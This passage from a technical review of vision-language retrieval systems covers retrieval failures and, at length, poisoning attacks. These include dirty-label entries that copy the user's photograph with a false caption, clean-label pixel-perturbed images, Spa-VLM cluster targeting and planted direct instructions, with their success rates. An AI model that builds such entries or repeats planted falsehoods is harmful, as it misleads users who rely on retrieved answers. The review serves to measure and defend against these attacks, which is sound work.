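| CamoDocs | Stored text | Black-box | Black-box | Chosen answer |
| HV-Attack | User's picture | White-box | Black-box | Any wrong answer |
| Medusa | User's picture | Black-box | Black-box | Chosen diagnosis |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because "attack success rate" has no fixed meaning. For a targeted poisoning attack on $M$ questions, let $r_i=1$ if the retriever returns a poisoned entry for question $i$, and $g_i=1$ if the model gives the attacker's answer. (Both are 0 otherwise.) Then

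$$\text{retrieval success}=\frac{\sum_i r_i}{M},\qquad \text{generation success}=\frac{\sum_i r_i g_i}{\sum_i r_i},\qquad \text{end-to-end success}=\frac{\sum_i r_i g_i}{M}$$

End-to-end success is retrieval success multiplied by generation success. If the retriever returns a poisoned entry for 80 of 100 questions and the model gives the attacker's answer to 60 of those 80, retrieval success is 80%, generation success is 75% and end-to-end success is 60%. Some papers divide by all $M$ questions when they report generation success, which makes the same attack look weaker at that step.

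The success rate in *PoisonedRAG* is $\sum_i g_i/M$, which does not check retrieval. It can be higher than end-to-end success because a model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. The gap should be small when that answer is implausible, such as Tim Cook running OpenAI. It could be large for yes-or-no questions, where a model that is guessing would give the attacker's answer about half the time.

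When only the user's picture changes, there is no poisoned entry to count. Shang and colleagues count how many of the returned reports describe the target disease, and score the final report separately. Luo and colleagues measure the relative fall in performance:

$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score before the attack and $s_{\text{adv}}$ the score after it. By this measure they report a success rate of 74.7% for BLIP-2 on InfoSeek with one of their retrievers. The accuracy behind that number fell from 21.6% to 5.5%, so the attack cost the model about 16 correct answers in every hundred questions.

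## When retrieval harms the answer without an attacker

Retrieval can make answers worse even when nobody has tampered with the knowledge base. Suppose again that a tourist asks when a parish church was completed. The retriever may return a similar-looking church, or it may find the right church but return a passage about the organ. The stored photograph and its caption may disagree. Even when the retrieved passage is correct, the VLM may give the wrong year after reading it, though it would have given the right one without it. These failures need different remedies, and researchers must know how often they happen to determine how much damage an attack adds.

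### Look-alikes

CLIP-style retrievers mostly match pictures by appearance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Visual Similarity* that this can fail when the same building looks very different from another angle or in another decade, and when two different buildings look nearly identical.

To fix this, they turned a VLM into a retriever and trained it on look-alikes. For each training picture, a CLIP-type model collected the fifty most similar entries other than the correct one. A second VLM then judged whether each entry showed the same thing as the picture. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the judge's raw scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", the entry's weight is

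$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how gradual the change is. Training pushed the retriever's similarities towards these weights. An entry that looks close but has a low weight is the most useful kind of example, because it is exactly the mistake that CLIP makes.

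Xu and colleagues then swapped this retriever into four published systems, testing one of them, EchoSight, both with and without its reranker. Accuracy rose by 4.5 to 9.2 points on Encyclopedic-VQA and by 7.3 to 9.3 points on InfoSeek. A better retriever helps even when a system has a reranker, because the reranker can only reorder what the retriever returns. EchoSight scored 19.4% on Encyclopedic-VQA without its reranker and 41.8% with it, and the new retriever raised the second figure to 51.0%.

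Another approach is to crop the picture. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (2026) uses an object detector to cut out the part that the question is about, so that the background doesn't affect the search. But *MMAgent-R$^2$* (2026), which reviews cropping and several other refinements, concludes that visual retrievers still tend to return similar-looking entries with the wrong facts. (Some entries, called hubs, also happen to lie close to many different queries and turn up for all of them.)

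Irrelevant passages that resemble relevant ones can cancel most of the benefit of retrieval. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek. The model scored 8.0% without retrieval and 24.2% with one passage from a CLIP retriever, but only 15.7% with three passages and 9.9% with five. With passages known to be relevant, accuracy stayed between 40% and 44% whether the model received one, three or five. The drop was therefore almost entirely due to the content of the extra passages. GPT-4o-mini, which kept improving up to twenty documents in the BERAG experiments, is probably better at ignoring irrelevant ones.

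### Blur, noise and poor light

Many real collections contain phone pictures and bad scans. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*RobustVisRAG*, 2026) tested how such images affect systems that search images of document pages. They added a synthetic defect, such as blur, noise or reduced resolution, to each page in a standard set, without changing the questions. They scored retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, in which a question earns 1 if the right page comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with nothing beyond tenth place. On a scale of 0 to 100, the original system's score fell from 77.6 to 66.0. Retrievers that depend on OCR lost much more, and the best of them fell from 74.9 to 48.5.

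Retrieving the right page isn't enough, because the generator also has to read it. Even when the generator received the correct page, its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 51.5%.

They also printed pages and photographed them to produce real blur, low light, low resolution, shadow and paper damage. On these 1,891 question-page pairs, they compared the original system with their own improved system and with a version of the original fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and synthetically damaged pages, using an existing method for making image encoders more robust.

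| Measure, on real damage | Original | Fine-tuned | RobustVisRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (mean reciprocal rank) | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| Accuracy with the correct page supplied | 62.7 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| End-to-end accuracy | 43.0 | 48.3 | 55.4 |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 7.35, 6.35 and 12.40 percentage points over the original system, which had never trained on damaged pages. The gains over the fine-tuned system are 4.4, 4.6 and 7.1 points.

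The method adds one extra token to the image encoder. The token collects information about the damage, and the rest of the encoder can't read from it. Training pulls the embeddings of clean and damaged copies of the same page together, and pushes the damaged copy's embedding away from what the token has collected. The token isn't needed after training, so answering a question takes no more computation than before.

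Restoring the images first lowered end-to-end accuracy on the photographed pages from 43.0% to 40.4%. A restored page can look better to a person without being easier for the model to find or read.

### The right topic, but no answer

*VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which someone asks whether an Estonian six-stringed kannel and an Irish bouzouki have the same number of strings. One retrieved text describes a musician on tour who played a song on the bouzouki. The text is about the right instrument but is useless because it doesn't mention the strings.

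Common retrieval scores can be high even when some of the needed evidence is missing. Hit@5, for example, counts a search as successful if any of the first five results is relevant. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions need several articles and images, evaluates a system with a high Hit@5 that answers few questions correctly because it finds only part of the evidence. When retrieval failed, every multimodal RAG system in the comparison did worse than GPT-4o answering from its parametric knowledge.

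Distractors are entries that resemble the evidence but don't help answer the question. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) tested six VLMs on eight datasets of charts, slides, scanned documents and photographs. Each model answered with the correct evidence alone, with that evidence plus distractors that CLIP rated as similar, and with distractors alone.

In *MRAG-Suite*, Ji concludes that distractors do serious harm, but the scores are mixed. Adding distractors lowered accuracy in 28 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in the other 20. The largest fall was on MRAG-Bench, a set of questions about photographs, where Phi-4 dropped from 27.9% to 2.4%. On technical plots, Phi-4 dropped from 32.1% to 6.7%. On charts, LLaVA-v1.6-34B rose from 13.9% to 18.1%. The paper's text gives LLaVA an overall accuracy of 47.8% on the filtered questions, but its table puts LLaVA no higher than 34.6%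 on any dataset, so small differences between these scores mean little.

Removing the correct evidence had a clearer effect, at least for documents. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 31.3% on scanned documents when given the right page and 1.2% when given only distractors. On MRAG-Bench it scored about 30% either way, presumably because it answered from its own knowledge and the user's picture. Ji also inspected 50 wrong answers by hand. In 40% of them, the system had found the correct image but the model misread or ignored it.

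### Training a model to judge each entry

One response to distractors is to have the generator assess every entry before it answers. Sun and colleagues built about 10,000 training examples from WebQA, with an average of five retrieved entries each, of which fewer than two were helpful. GPT-4o summarized each entry, explained why it was or wasn't helpful, and wrote a conclusion based on the helpful ones. People checked cases where GPT-4o's judgement disagreed with WebQA's labels.

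Training has two stages. The model first learns the format by imitating a small part of the data. Then it practises with reinforcement learning, in which it writes several responses to the same question and training favours the parts that score above the group's average. Let $H_j$ be the model's judgement of entry $j$ (helpful or not), $H_j^*$ the correct label, and $C_j$ whether the conclusion cites the entry. For $n$ entries, the two main rewards are

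$$r_h=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[H_j=H_j^*],\qquad r_c=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[C_j=H_j]$$

The model earns $r_h$ for judging entries correctly and $r_c$ for citing exactly the entries it judged helpful. A third reward covers format. None of the three depends on whether the final answer is correct. The usual algorithm, GRPO, applies the sum of the rewards to every token, so a bad conclusion can reduce the credit for a good judgement. Sun and colleagues instead apply $r_h$ only to the judgements and $r_c$ only to the conclusion.

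The test had 858 questions, and each model received the helpful entries plus up to five unhelpful ones. GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Untrained, none added | Untrained, five added | Trained, none added | Trained, five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.8 | 37.3 | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4 | 51.8 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.3 | 55.0 | 64.2 | 60.4 |

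For the untrained Qwen2.5-VL, a single unhelpful entry caused most of the loss, lowering its score from 62.4 to 55.5. Ordinary GRPO training raised the model's score with five unhelpful entries to 58.9, about five points below the new method. An earlier approach, *SURf* (2024), mixes helpful and unhelpful entries in training but supervises only the final answer. It scored 54.7 on the same test, and it made InternVL3 worse even with no unhelpful entries.

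With a real retriever, the gain from training depends on how many entries the retriever returns. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 40.0 to 47.2 with fifteen entries but lowered it from 37.6 to 33.9 with two. All these scores are far below those in the table because the retriever often misses the helpful entries, and judging the retrieved entries cannot recover the missing ones.

### When the picture and the text disagree

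The image and text in a knowledge-base entry can contradict each other. For example, a photograph may show a church with one tower while the text mentions two, perhaps because the photograph predates the second tower or shows the wrong church. Retrieved text can also contradict the user's own image or the model's parametric knowledge. *CC-VQA* (2026) studies the last case, in which similarity search retrieves inaccurate text.

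No fixed rule about which source to trust can settle all of these cases. The text is normally the better source for the completion date, while a recent photograph is better for the number of towers today. Ji finds that models given conflicting evidence tend to commit to either the image or the text. This finding rests partly on the share of supported statements that both the image and the text support. A low share is only weak evidence that a model has committed to one source, since the image and the text may support different statements.

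Instructing a model to favor the image over retrieved text does little to improve its answers. In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) gave MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, each chest X-ray with its correct radiology report and four reports from similar X-rays. An instruction to ignore any text that contradicted the image lowered the average score from 66.3 to 65.4. Across all six combinations of model and test they tried, such instructions changed the score by about −1.0 to +1.2 points.

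### Correct evidence, wrong answer

Jung and Wang were looking for cases in which a model answers correctly without retrieval and wrongly once it receives accurate evidence. They call this recorruption. For answers that are simply right or wrong, let $a$ be the accuracy without retrieval, $d$ the share of right answers that retrieval turns wrong, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it turns right. Accuracy with retrieval is then

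$$a'=a(1-d)+(1-a)c$$

so retrieval helps only if

$$\frac{c}{d}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Retrieval improves accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which is harder when the model already gets most of them right. EarthDial, a VLM for satellite images, identified the type of scene correctly 93.1% of the time without retrieval. To break even, the share of wrong answers that retrieval fixed had to be 13.6 times the share of right answers it spoiled, but it was only 9.4 times. Retrieval also lowered the accuracy of SkySenseGPT, a weaker model for the same task that started at 68.9%. For every hundred images, it fixed about 14 answers and spoiled about 17.

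The table covers all six combinations. "Lost" is $d$ as a percentage, except for the chest X-rays, where reports can be partly right and the figure is the average number of points lost. BAIR is Jung and Wang's remedy. (They give the size of the Qwen model as 7B in some places and 3B in others.)

| Model and test | No retrieval | Retrieval | Lost | Retrieval + BAIR | Lost with BAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
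| MedGemma-4B, chest X-rays | 63.8 | 66.3 | 13.6 | 68.3 | 8.4 |
| CheXagent-8B, chest X-rays | 65.5 | 64.6 | 10.4 | 66.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, gender in photographs | 84.9 | 84.3 | 5.4 | 88.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B, gender in photographs | 90.2 | 90.9 | 2.6 | 91.0 | 2.5 |
| SkySenseGPT-7B, satellite images | 68.9 | 65.7 | 24.8 | 66.3 | 23.6 |
| EarthDial, satellite images | 93.1 | 91.3 | 6.5 | 91.7 | 5.9 |

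Jung and Wang's description of the evidence as perfectly accurate needs some qualification. The X-ray and satellite tests mixed one correct text with four distractors. In the gender test, the model wrote a short story about a person in a photograph and had to choose "he" or "she". The retrieved text was a gender-neutral introduction to the person's profession, which was accurate but irrelevant to that choice. Some of what they call recorruption is therefore another case of the distractor problem.

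#### What happens to the model's attention

A VLM gives every token in its input an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the next step. The weights add up to one, so text and image compete for them. Jung and Wang examined the weights $A_i$ just before the model produces its first word. With $V$ the set of image tokens, they measured the image's total share and how concentrated it is:

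$$M=\sum_{i\in V}A_i,\qquad S=1-\frac{-\sum_{i\in V}\hat A_i\log\hat A_i}{\log|V|},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i}{M}$$

$S$ is 1 if all the image's attention falls on one patch and 0 if it is spread evenly. Adding retrieved text lowered both $M$ and $S$. A fall in $M$ is expected with a longer input, but $S$ need not fall with it, so the model's attention within the image also became less selective. Zhao and colleagues independently found that relevant text reduced the image's share of attention by 12% to 41%, depending on the model.

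MedGemma's reports overlapped most with the end of the retrieved text, and accuracy was highest when the correct evidence was in the last fifth. Jung and Wang infer that the model succeeds in many cases because it copies from the end and the answer happens to be there.

They support this by showing that $M$ and $S$ look the same in successes and failures. But that result weakens the diagnosis, because a pattern present in both can't explain why only some answers stayed correct. Better evidence comes from changing the attention and seeing whether the answers improve.

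BAIR does this. It first runs the model without the retrieved text to measure $M$ and $S$ for that particular picture and question. In the real run, it rescales the image tokens' raw scores until the original sharpness returns, then adds the same constant $b$ to all of them. If $E_V$ and $E_T$ are the sums of the exponentiated scores for image and text, and $M^*$ is the target share, the constant follows from

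$$M^*=\frac{e^{b}E_V}{e^{b}E_V+E_T}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\log\frac{M^*}{1-M^*}+\log\frac{E_T}{E_V}$$

A tunable factor sets how far the scores move towards this target, and moving them halfway worked best on the chest X-rays. BAIR also lowers the scores of text near the beginning or end if the model is favouring it. The method needs no training and adds 5% to 10% to the running time, but it requires access to the model's internals.

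BAIR improved on plain retrieval in all six combinations, so attention is at least part of the cause. Its effect varied widely, cutting MedGemma's losses by more than a third but barely changing SkySenseGPT's, and both satellite models still did better with no retrieval. On satellite images, an existing tool that shortens the retrieved text worked better than BAIR, bringing SkySenseGPT to 70.0% and EarthDial to 94.4%. This fits the suspicion that distractors caused much of the loss on those images.

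Zhao and colleagues use a simpler method, MAD-RAG, which places the question both before and after the retrieved text and mixes the attention of the first copy into the second. On OK-VQA, it recovered 74.7% of the answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B got right without retrieval but wrong with it. That figure overstates the benefit because it covers only questions that plain retrieval got wrong, so it leaves out any new errors the method introduces. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 70.2%, and repeating the question without changing the attention already gave 69.7%.

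### An honest mistake and a planted one

Suppose a volunteer mistypes 1847 as 1874 in a caption, and an attacker deliberately writes the same caption under the same photograph. The two entries have the same embedding and rank, and the generator receives the same tokens. Ha and colleagues define poisoning as deliberate injection, but the entry doesn't show whether the error was deliberate, so a detector that sees only the entry must flag both versions or neither.

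A content filter should look for false entries, whoever wrote them. Checking the year against the parish records catches the error whether it was accidental or deliberate, and it needs correcting either way. Flagging the volunteer's caption is a false alarm only if the operator treats the flag as an accusation, for example by closing the account. To judge intent, the operator needs other evidence, such as the contributor's other edits. Some attacks are easier to recognise, since honest contributors rarely upload pictures with optimised pixel noise or captions that repeat a likely question word for word.

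Checking that entries are true isn't enough either, because distractors can be entirely true. An attacker could in principle add accurate but useless entries to crowd out the one with the answer.

Whether an error is deliberate matters most for estimating the risk. If one caption in a hundred has a wrong year and the mistakes are independent, the chance that three entries about the same church are all wrong is one in a million. A majority vote would then be a good safeguard, but it fails when an attacker writes all three entries or when honest contributors have copied the same mistake from one another.

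An attacker can also keep trying. A filter that misses 2% of accidental false captions may be tolerable. But if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, an attacker who can test a hundred variants has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. Results on natural distractors are therefore weak evidence of protection from attacks. Sun and colleagues use labels that mark whether an entry helps to answer the question, and a planted caption with a false date would seem very helpful.

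Ordinary retrieval failures also affect how researchers should measure attacks. SkySenseGPT lost a quarter of its correct answers when retrieval was added, with no attacker involved. A study of an untargeted attack that used accuracy without retrieval as its baseline would count such losses as effects of the attack, so the baseline should be the same system with a clean knowledge base.

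## How a planted entry changes the answer to one chosen question

An attacker who wants the tourist to hear 1874 needs a false entry that meets two requirements. The retriever has to rank it above enough genuine entries to retrieve it, and the VLM has to answer 1874 after reading it. Zou and colleagues set out both requirements for text collections in *PoisonedRAG*. The same requirements apply to entries with images, but images can make the first one much easier to meet.

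### Two conditions

Write $q$ for the user's picture and question together, $s(q,e)$ for the similarity between the query and an entry $e$, and $s_{(k)}(q)$ for the $k$-th highest similarity among the honest entries. The retriever includes a single planted entry $p$ in its list of $k$ if

$$s(q,p)>s_{(k)}(q)$$

This is the retrieval condition. With $k=1$ the planted entry must beat every honest one, and with $k=5$ it only has to beat the fifth best. The generation condition is that the VLM gives the attacker's answer $R$ when it reads the entry:

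$$\mathrm{VLM}(q,\{p\})=R$$

An attacker can check the second condition offline with any VLM, since it involves no other entries. In a real system, the VLM receives the whole list $Z$, so the attacker needs $\mathrm{VLM}(q,Z)=R$ with $p$ somewhere in $Z$. The single-entry condition only approximates this requirement, and the approximation gets worse as $Z$ includes more legitimate entries.

A planted entry must meet both conditions to change the answer. A copy of the tourist's photograph captioned "a church on a sunny day" would rank near the top but would only take up a place in the results. A passage that gives the year as 1874 and is paired with a picture of a tractor might lead any VLM that received it to answer 1874, but an image search for the church wouldn't return it.

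In *Spa-VLM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made altered pictures that the retriever would match to the user's picture, and false texts that would mislead the model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 0% of the target questions when they planted the pictures and texts in separate entries, but to 83% on one collection and 87% on the other when they put each picture and its text in the same entry.

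A planted entry must be retrieved for the chosen question and then mislead the model. These two requirements can conflict in a text-only collection, where the same text has to meet both. An entry with an image and text can avoid this conflict by using the image to get retrieved and the text to mislead the model.

### A copied photograph wins the ranking

In the church example, the tourist's photograph has the embedding $(1,0,0)$ and the question has the embedding $(0,1,0)$. The correct entry A scores 0.76 with fused embeddings. Suppose the attacker plants an entry D that contains an exact copy of the tourist's photograph and has the same text embedding as A, $(0,0.8,0.6)$. This is realistic because the attacker can copy A's passage and change 1847 to 1874, which would barely change the embedding.

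$$D=\frac{(1,\,0.8,\,0.6)}{1.414},\qquad \cos(q,D)=\frac{1+0.8}{1.414\times1.414}\approx0.90$$

D scores 0.14 higher than A, and the whole difference comes from the picture because the two texts have the same embedding. D's picture has a similarity of 1 to the tourist's, compared with 0.9 for A's, which raises the numerator from 1.7 to 1.8. This explains only part of the gain, since on its own it would raise the score to just 0.80.

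The rest of D's lead comes from the denominator. A's picture and text vectors both have a component in the third direction, where the query has none, so adding them makes A's vector longer without bringing it closer to the query. In a real embedding, that direction represents whatever the entry contains that the user neither showed nor asked about, such as scaffolding on the tower. A copy of the user's own photograph contains nothing extra. If the system concatenates the two vectors instead of adding them, this second advantage disappears, and D leads by only 0.90 to 0.85.

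By the same arithmetic, an entry with no picture whose text repeated the question would have the embedding $(0,1,0)$ and score $1/1.414\approx0.71$. It would rank below A but above B, the similar church in the next town, which scored 0.53. With $k=2$, the retriever would return it.

Yu and colleagues overstate their case when they say in their abstract that text-only poisoning always fails in multimodal systems. PoisonedRAG reached only 1% to 2% in their tests, but their retriever searches by picture alone, so it rarely finds a planted text that lacks a suitable picture. Such an attack would have a better chance against a retriever that also compares text.

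### Entries that match and entries that don't

*Spa-VLM*, *PoisonedEye* and *Poisoned-MRAG*, all from 2025, each present their attack as the first of its kind on these systems. *Poisoned-MRAG*, later renamed MRAG-Corrupter, introduced two ways to build a planted entry.

A dirty-label entry, such as Entry D, pairs the user's own unaltered picture with a text that supports the false answer. The image and the text don't match because the text misdescribes what the picture shows.

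To make a clean-label entry, the attacker starts with a picture that fits the false text, then makes small pixel changes that move the picture's embedding towards the target query. The picture looks unchanged to a person and still matches its caption, so someone reviewing new entries would have little reason to object.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples of a clean-label entry, a user shows the system a picture of an aircraft and asks who developed it. The correct answer is Boeing. The planted text describes the aircraft in its own picture as the C919, developed by the Chinese manufacturer COMAC, and the system answers COMAC. If that picture does show a C919, the claim about its developer is true, and a fact-checker could approve the entry. The error occurs only when someone asks the question and the system matches the user's picture to one of a different aircraft.

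Reviewers can't always spot a dirty-label entry by comparing its image with its text. An aviation enthusiast would notice a Boeing captioned as a C919. But nobody can tell from a photograph of a church that it dates from 1847 and not 1874, so entry D would look fine to any reviewer who didn't check the records. For dates, prices and architects' names, the simpler dirty-label method is almost as stealthy as the clean-label one. The extra work of a clean-label entry is worthwhile mainly when the picture itself could reveal that the text is false.

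### What *Poisoned-MRAG* found

*Poisoned-MRAG* tested its attack on two collections, with 481,782 image-text pairs from InfoSeek and 335,135 from OVEN. Each collection had 50 target questions, with five planted pairs per question, and the retriever passed the top three entries to the VLM. On InfoSeek, the attack succeeded an average of 98% of the time across eight VLMs with dirty-label entries and 90% with clean-label ones. The attack also outperformed the existing methods it was compared with.

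Five planted pairs are more than enough to fill all three places in the retrieved results. If they all rank above the genuine entries, the VLM receives only planted evidence, and the experiment measures how often it repeats that evidence. A high score is unsurprising, since VLMs follow retrieved text closely even without an attacker. The score fairly describes what could happen to a system that returns three entries, but it is little evidence of how a VLM chooses between a true entry and a false one.

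The number of questions is also small. If one model gives the attacker's answer to 45 of 50 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. Averaging over eight models reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because all eight answer the same questions.

In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) reran the clean-label attack on an undefended system as a baseline and got a noticeably lower success rate on InfoSeek than the original study. The retriever ranked a planted entry first for 100% of the questions, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 60%. By their measure of fidelity, 30% of the answers still agreed with those of the clean system.

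So all the failures in that run happened at the generation step. A VLM that receives both the user's picture and the planted one may sometimes detect that they show different things. A dirty-label entry avoids this mismatch because the two pictures are the same. The gap between 90% and 60% could also come from the choice of VLM or questions. Perfect retrieval doesn't guarantee the planted answer, and 60% is probably the safer estimate for the clean-label attack on an unfamiliar system.

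Attacks under tighter constraints succeed at similar rates. Ha and colleagues report a success rate of up to 56% for their targeted attack when the attacker has restricted access. The attack in *Vis-Poison*, by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), changed only the picture and required no knowledge of the system's internals. Its end-to-end success rate was 40% to 65% on collections of 30,000 entries.

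Liang and colleagues tested the attack on VLMs that could answer correctly from parametric knowledge alone. It still succeeded more than 60% of the time on average. A better-informed model may therefore not be much safer, at least when the false evidence is a convincing picture.

### What the attacker has to know

Dirty-label poisoning appears to need no access to anything except the collection. The attacker doesn't have to know which retriever the system uses, because for any image encoder $f$ and any picture $x$,

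$$\cos\big(f(x),f(x)\big)=1$$

An attacker who plants a copy of the question's image doesn't need access to the retriever, because an image is always its own nearest neighbour if the system processes both copies the same way. The attacker doesn't need the VLM's weights either, since a plainly written false passage tends to work on most models. The attack is therefore black-box for both the retriever and the VLM.

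But the attacker needs the user's exact picture in advance. People often ask about published pictures, such as a manufacturer's product photograph, a news picture or a reproduction of a painting, and an attacker can download the same file. An attacker can't get the tourist's photograph in advance, because it doesn't exist until the tourist takes it, and an outsider normally can't get a patient's scan before the doctor submits it. Benchmarks don't show this difference because each question comes with a fixed image file.

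The clean-label method requires more of the attacker, who must work out which pixel changes move an embedding towards the query. This requires the retriever's weights, or those of a model similar enough that the same changes work on both. Transfer between models can be unreliable, as the uneven results of *Medusa* on different retrievers suggest.

| Attack | User's exact picture | The question | Retriever's weights |
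|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Clean-label | Needed | Needed | Needed, or a close substitute |
| Spa-VLM | Not needed, only similar pictures | Needed | Needed, and the reranker's |

An attacker can anticipate the question more easily than the picture, and doesn't have to guess the question's exact wording. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 83% on one collection and rose from 83% to 85% on the other.

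### When the user takes a different photograph

Suppose a second tourist photographs the same church from further down the street, and the new picture has the embedding $(0.95,0,0.312)$. Its similarity to the copied photograph in D is 0.95. Its similarity to the picture in the honest entry A is

$$0.95\times0.9+0.312\times0.436\approx0.99$$

In an image-only search, A now ranks first. D's photograph was a perfect match for the first tourist, but for the second it is just another picture of the church, with no advantage over the genuine ones. With fused embeddings, D would keep its lead in this example, 0.97 to 0.88, because A's vector is still the longer one.

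D has slipped to second place, but that can still be enough, because any system that returns at least two entries will pass it on. Competing on equal terms also favours the attacker when the collection has few honest photographs of the subject. It may have hundreds of a famous cathedral, one of them probably taken from almost the same spot as the user's, but only one of the parish church. The VLM also depends most on retrieval for obscure subjects.

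An attacker with the retriever's weights can do better than equal terms. Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the embeddings of many photographs of the same thing, each of length one, and let $\bar v$ be their mean. If a planted picture has the embedding $u$, also of length one, its average similarity to those photographs is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u\cdot v_i=u\cdot\bar v\le\lVert\bar v\rVert$$

The planted picture's average similarity, $u\cdot\bar v$, reaches its maximum of $\lVert\bar v\rVert$ when $u$ points in the same direction as $\bar v$. For a real photograph $v_j$ the average similarity is $v_j\cdot\bar v$, and the mean of that over all the photographs is $\lVert\bar v\rVert^2$. This is lower than $\lVert\bar v\rVert$, because $\lVert\bar v\rVert$ is less than one unless all the photographs have the same embedding. If $\lVert\bar v\rVert=0.9$, the ideal planted picture has an average similarity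 of 0.90 to what visitors submit, and a typical real one has 0.81. The planted picture can therefore match what visitors submit better, on average, than real pictures of the church do.

This is an upper limit, and the attacker may not reach it with changes small enough to escape notice. A legitimate entry also doesn't need a high average, because it only has to be the best match for one particular photograph, and a large set of legitimate pictures may well contain such a match.

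#### How *Spa-VLM* uses this

Yu and colleagues target a class of pictures, such as photographs of one rare animal, and chosen questions about those pictures. The attacker gathers other pictures of the same class, embeds them and sorts the embeddings into clusters. The attacker can then aim each planted picture at the centre of one cluster. A single mean of all the embeddings would be a poor target if, for example, half the photographs showed a church's tower and half its interior, because it would fall between the two groups and be close to neither.

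The attacker makes the planted pictures from images of something else and may change each pixel value by up to 5% of the brightness range. That is about 13/255, somewhat more than the 8/255 common in this literature. Yu and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible.

For the text, a VLM writes a short passage that supports the false answer, and the attacker rewrites it until a test model gives that answer. Another step is supposed to bring the passage's embedding closer to the query so that the reranker ranks it higher. The description of this step doesn't clearly explain how the improved embedding becomes readable text again. How much the step contributes is also unclear, since the attack did almost as well on systems without a reranker.

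The target system follows EchoSight. A CLIP-type retriever compares the user's picture with the stored pictures and returns all the text sections of the five closest matches. A reranker then scores the sections against the picture and the question together. Finally, a text-only language model answers the question. This model is Mistral-7B for Encyclopedic-VQA and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA for InfoSeek.

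Yu and colleagues chose 2,000 target questions, in ten rounds of 200. For each question, they wrote a false answer by hand and planted five entries. They counted an attack as successful if the system's answer contained the false one. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| What the attacker plants | Encyclopedic-VQA, 2 million entries | InfoSeek, 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures and false texts, in separate entries | 0 | 0 |
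| Texts of random characters | 0 | 1 |
| PoisonedRAG texts | 2 | 1 |
| A direct instruction to give the false answer | 63 | 46 |
| Spa-VLM, system without reranker | 83 | 83 |
| Spa-VLM, system with reranker | 87 | 83 |

The first row also shows that the model almost never gave the attacker's answer by chance, so these scores should be close to end-to-end success even though they don't measure retrieval.

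The row for direct instructions is hard to interpret because it has no retrieval figure. An instruction stored as text with no matching picture should fail in an image search, just as the PoisonedRAG texts did, so presumably it went straight into the model's prompt. If so, the row tests only generation, and the instruction still misled these small models less often than a plausible falsehood that first had to be retrieved.

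Between 84% and 85% of the passages the reranker returned were planted, nearly the same as the share of questions on which the attack succeeded. This suggests that the attack mostly succeeded or failed at retrieval, and that the model usually gave the false answer once it received the planted passages. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite in their clean-label run, where retrieval never failed but generation often did.

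The difference in generators may explain some of this. In *Spa-VLM*, the model that writes the answer receives no pictures. If the question is who developed "this aircraft", only the retrieved passage identifies the aircraft, so the model can't detect that the passage is about a different one. A VLM that receives both pictures might detect the mismatch. Testing *Spa-VLM* against such a generator would be useful, because the 83% to 87% might drop considerably.

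Zhang and colleagues also extend their attack from one query to a whole class, using a single planted entry. When Liu and colleagues re-ran the attack on two sets of pictures, the retriever put the planted entry in its top three for 88% to 89% of queries. The attack succeeded for 81% of queries about places and 63% of queries on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of animals and objects. An attacker who can't obtain the user's photograph is therefore somewhat less effective, but can still often succeed with access to the retriever's weights.

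There is much less evidence about attackers who have neither the photograph nor the weights. Yu and colleagues list the need for the weights as a limitation and didn't test the attack without them.

### The size of the collection, and the length of the list

The share of the collection that an attacker alters has little to do with how hard the attack is, although papers on poisoning often stress how small that share is. Five pairs among 481,782, for example, is about one in a hundred thousand. But a planted entry about a church competes only with the few entries that resemble the query, and their number depends on how well the collection covers that church. In the *Spa-VLM* results, the attack did slightly better on the collection that was twenty times larger, although the questions and the language models also differed.

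The number of entries the system retrieves matters more. If the attacker plants $N$ entries for a question and the retriever returns $k$, at least $k-N$ of the returned entries must be genuine. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, $N=5$ and $k=3$, so no genuine entry is guaranteed, and the attack succeeds less often once $k$ exceeds $N$. Yu and colleagues find the same when they vary the number of entries that the image search passes to the reranker.

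| Entries returned by the image search | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with EVA-CLIP, the default retriever (%) | 83 | 78 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Success with OpenAI's CLIP (%) | 85 | 85 | 69 | 68 | 65 |

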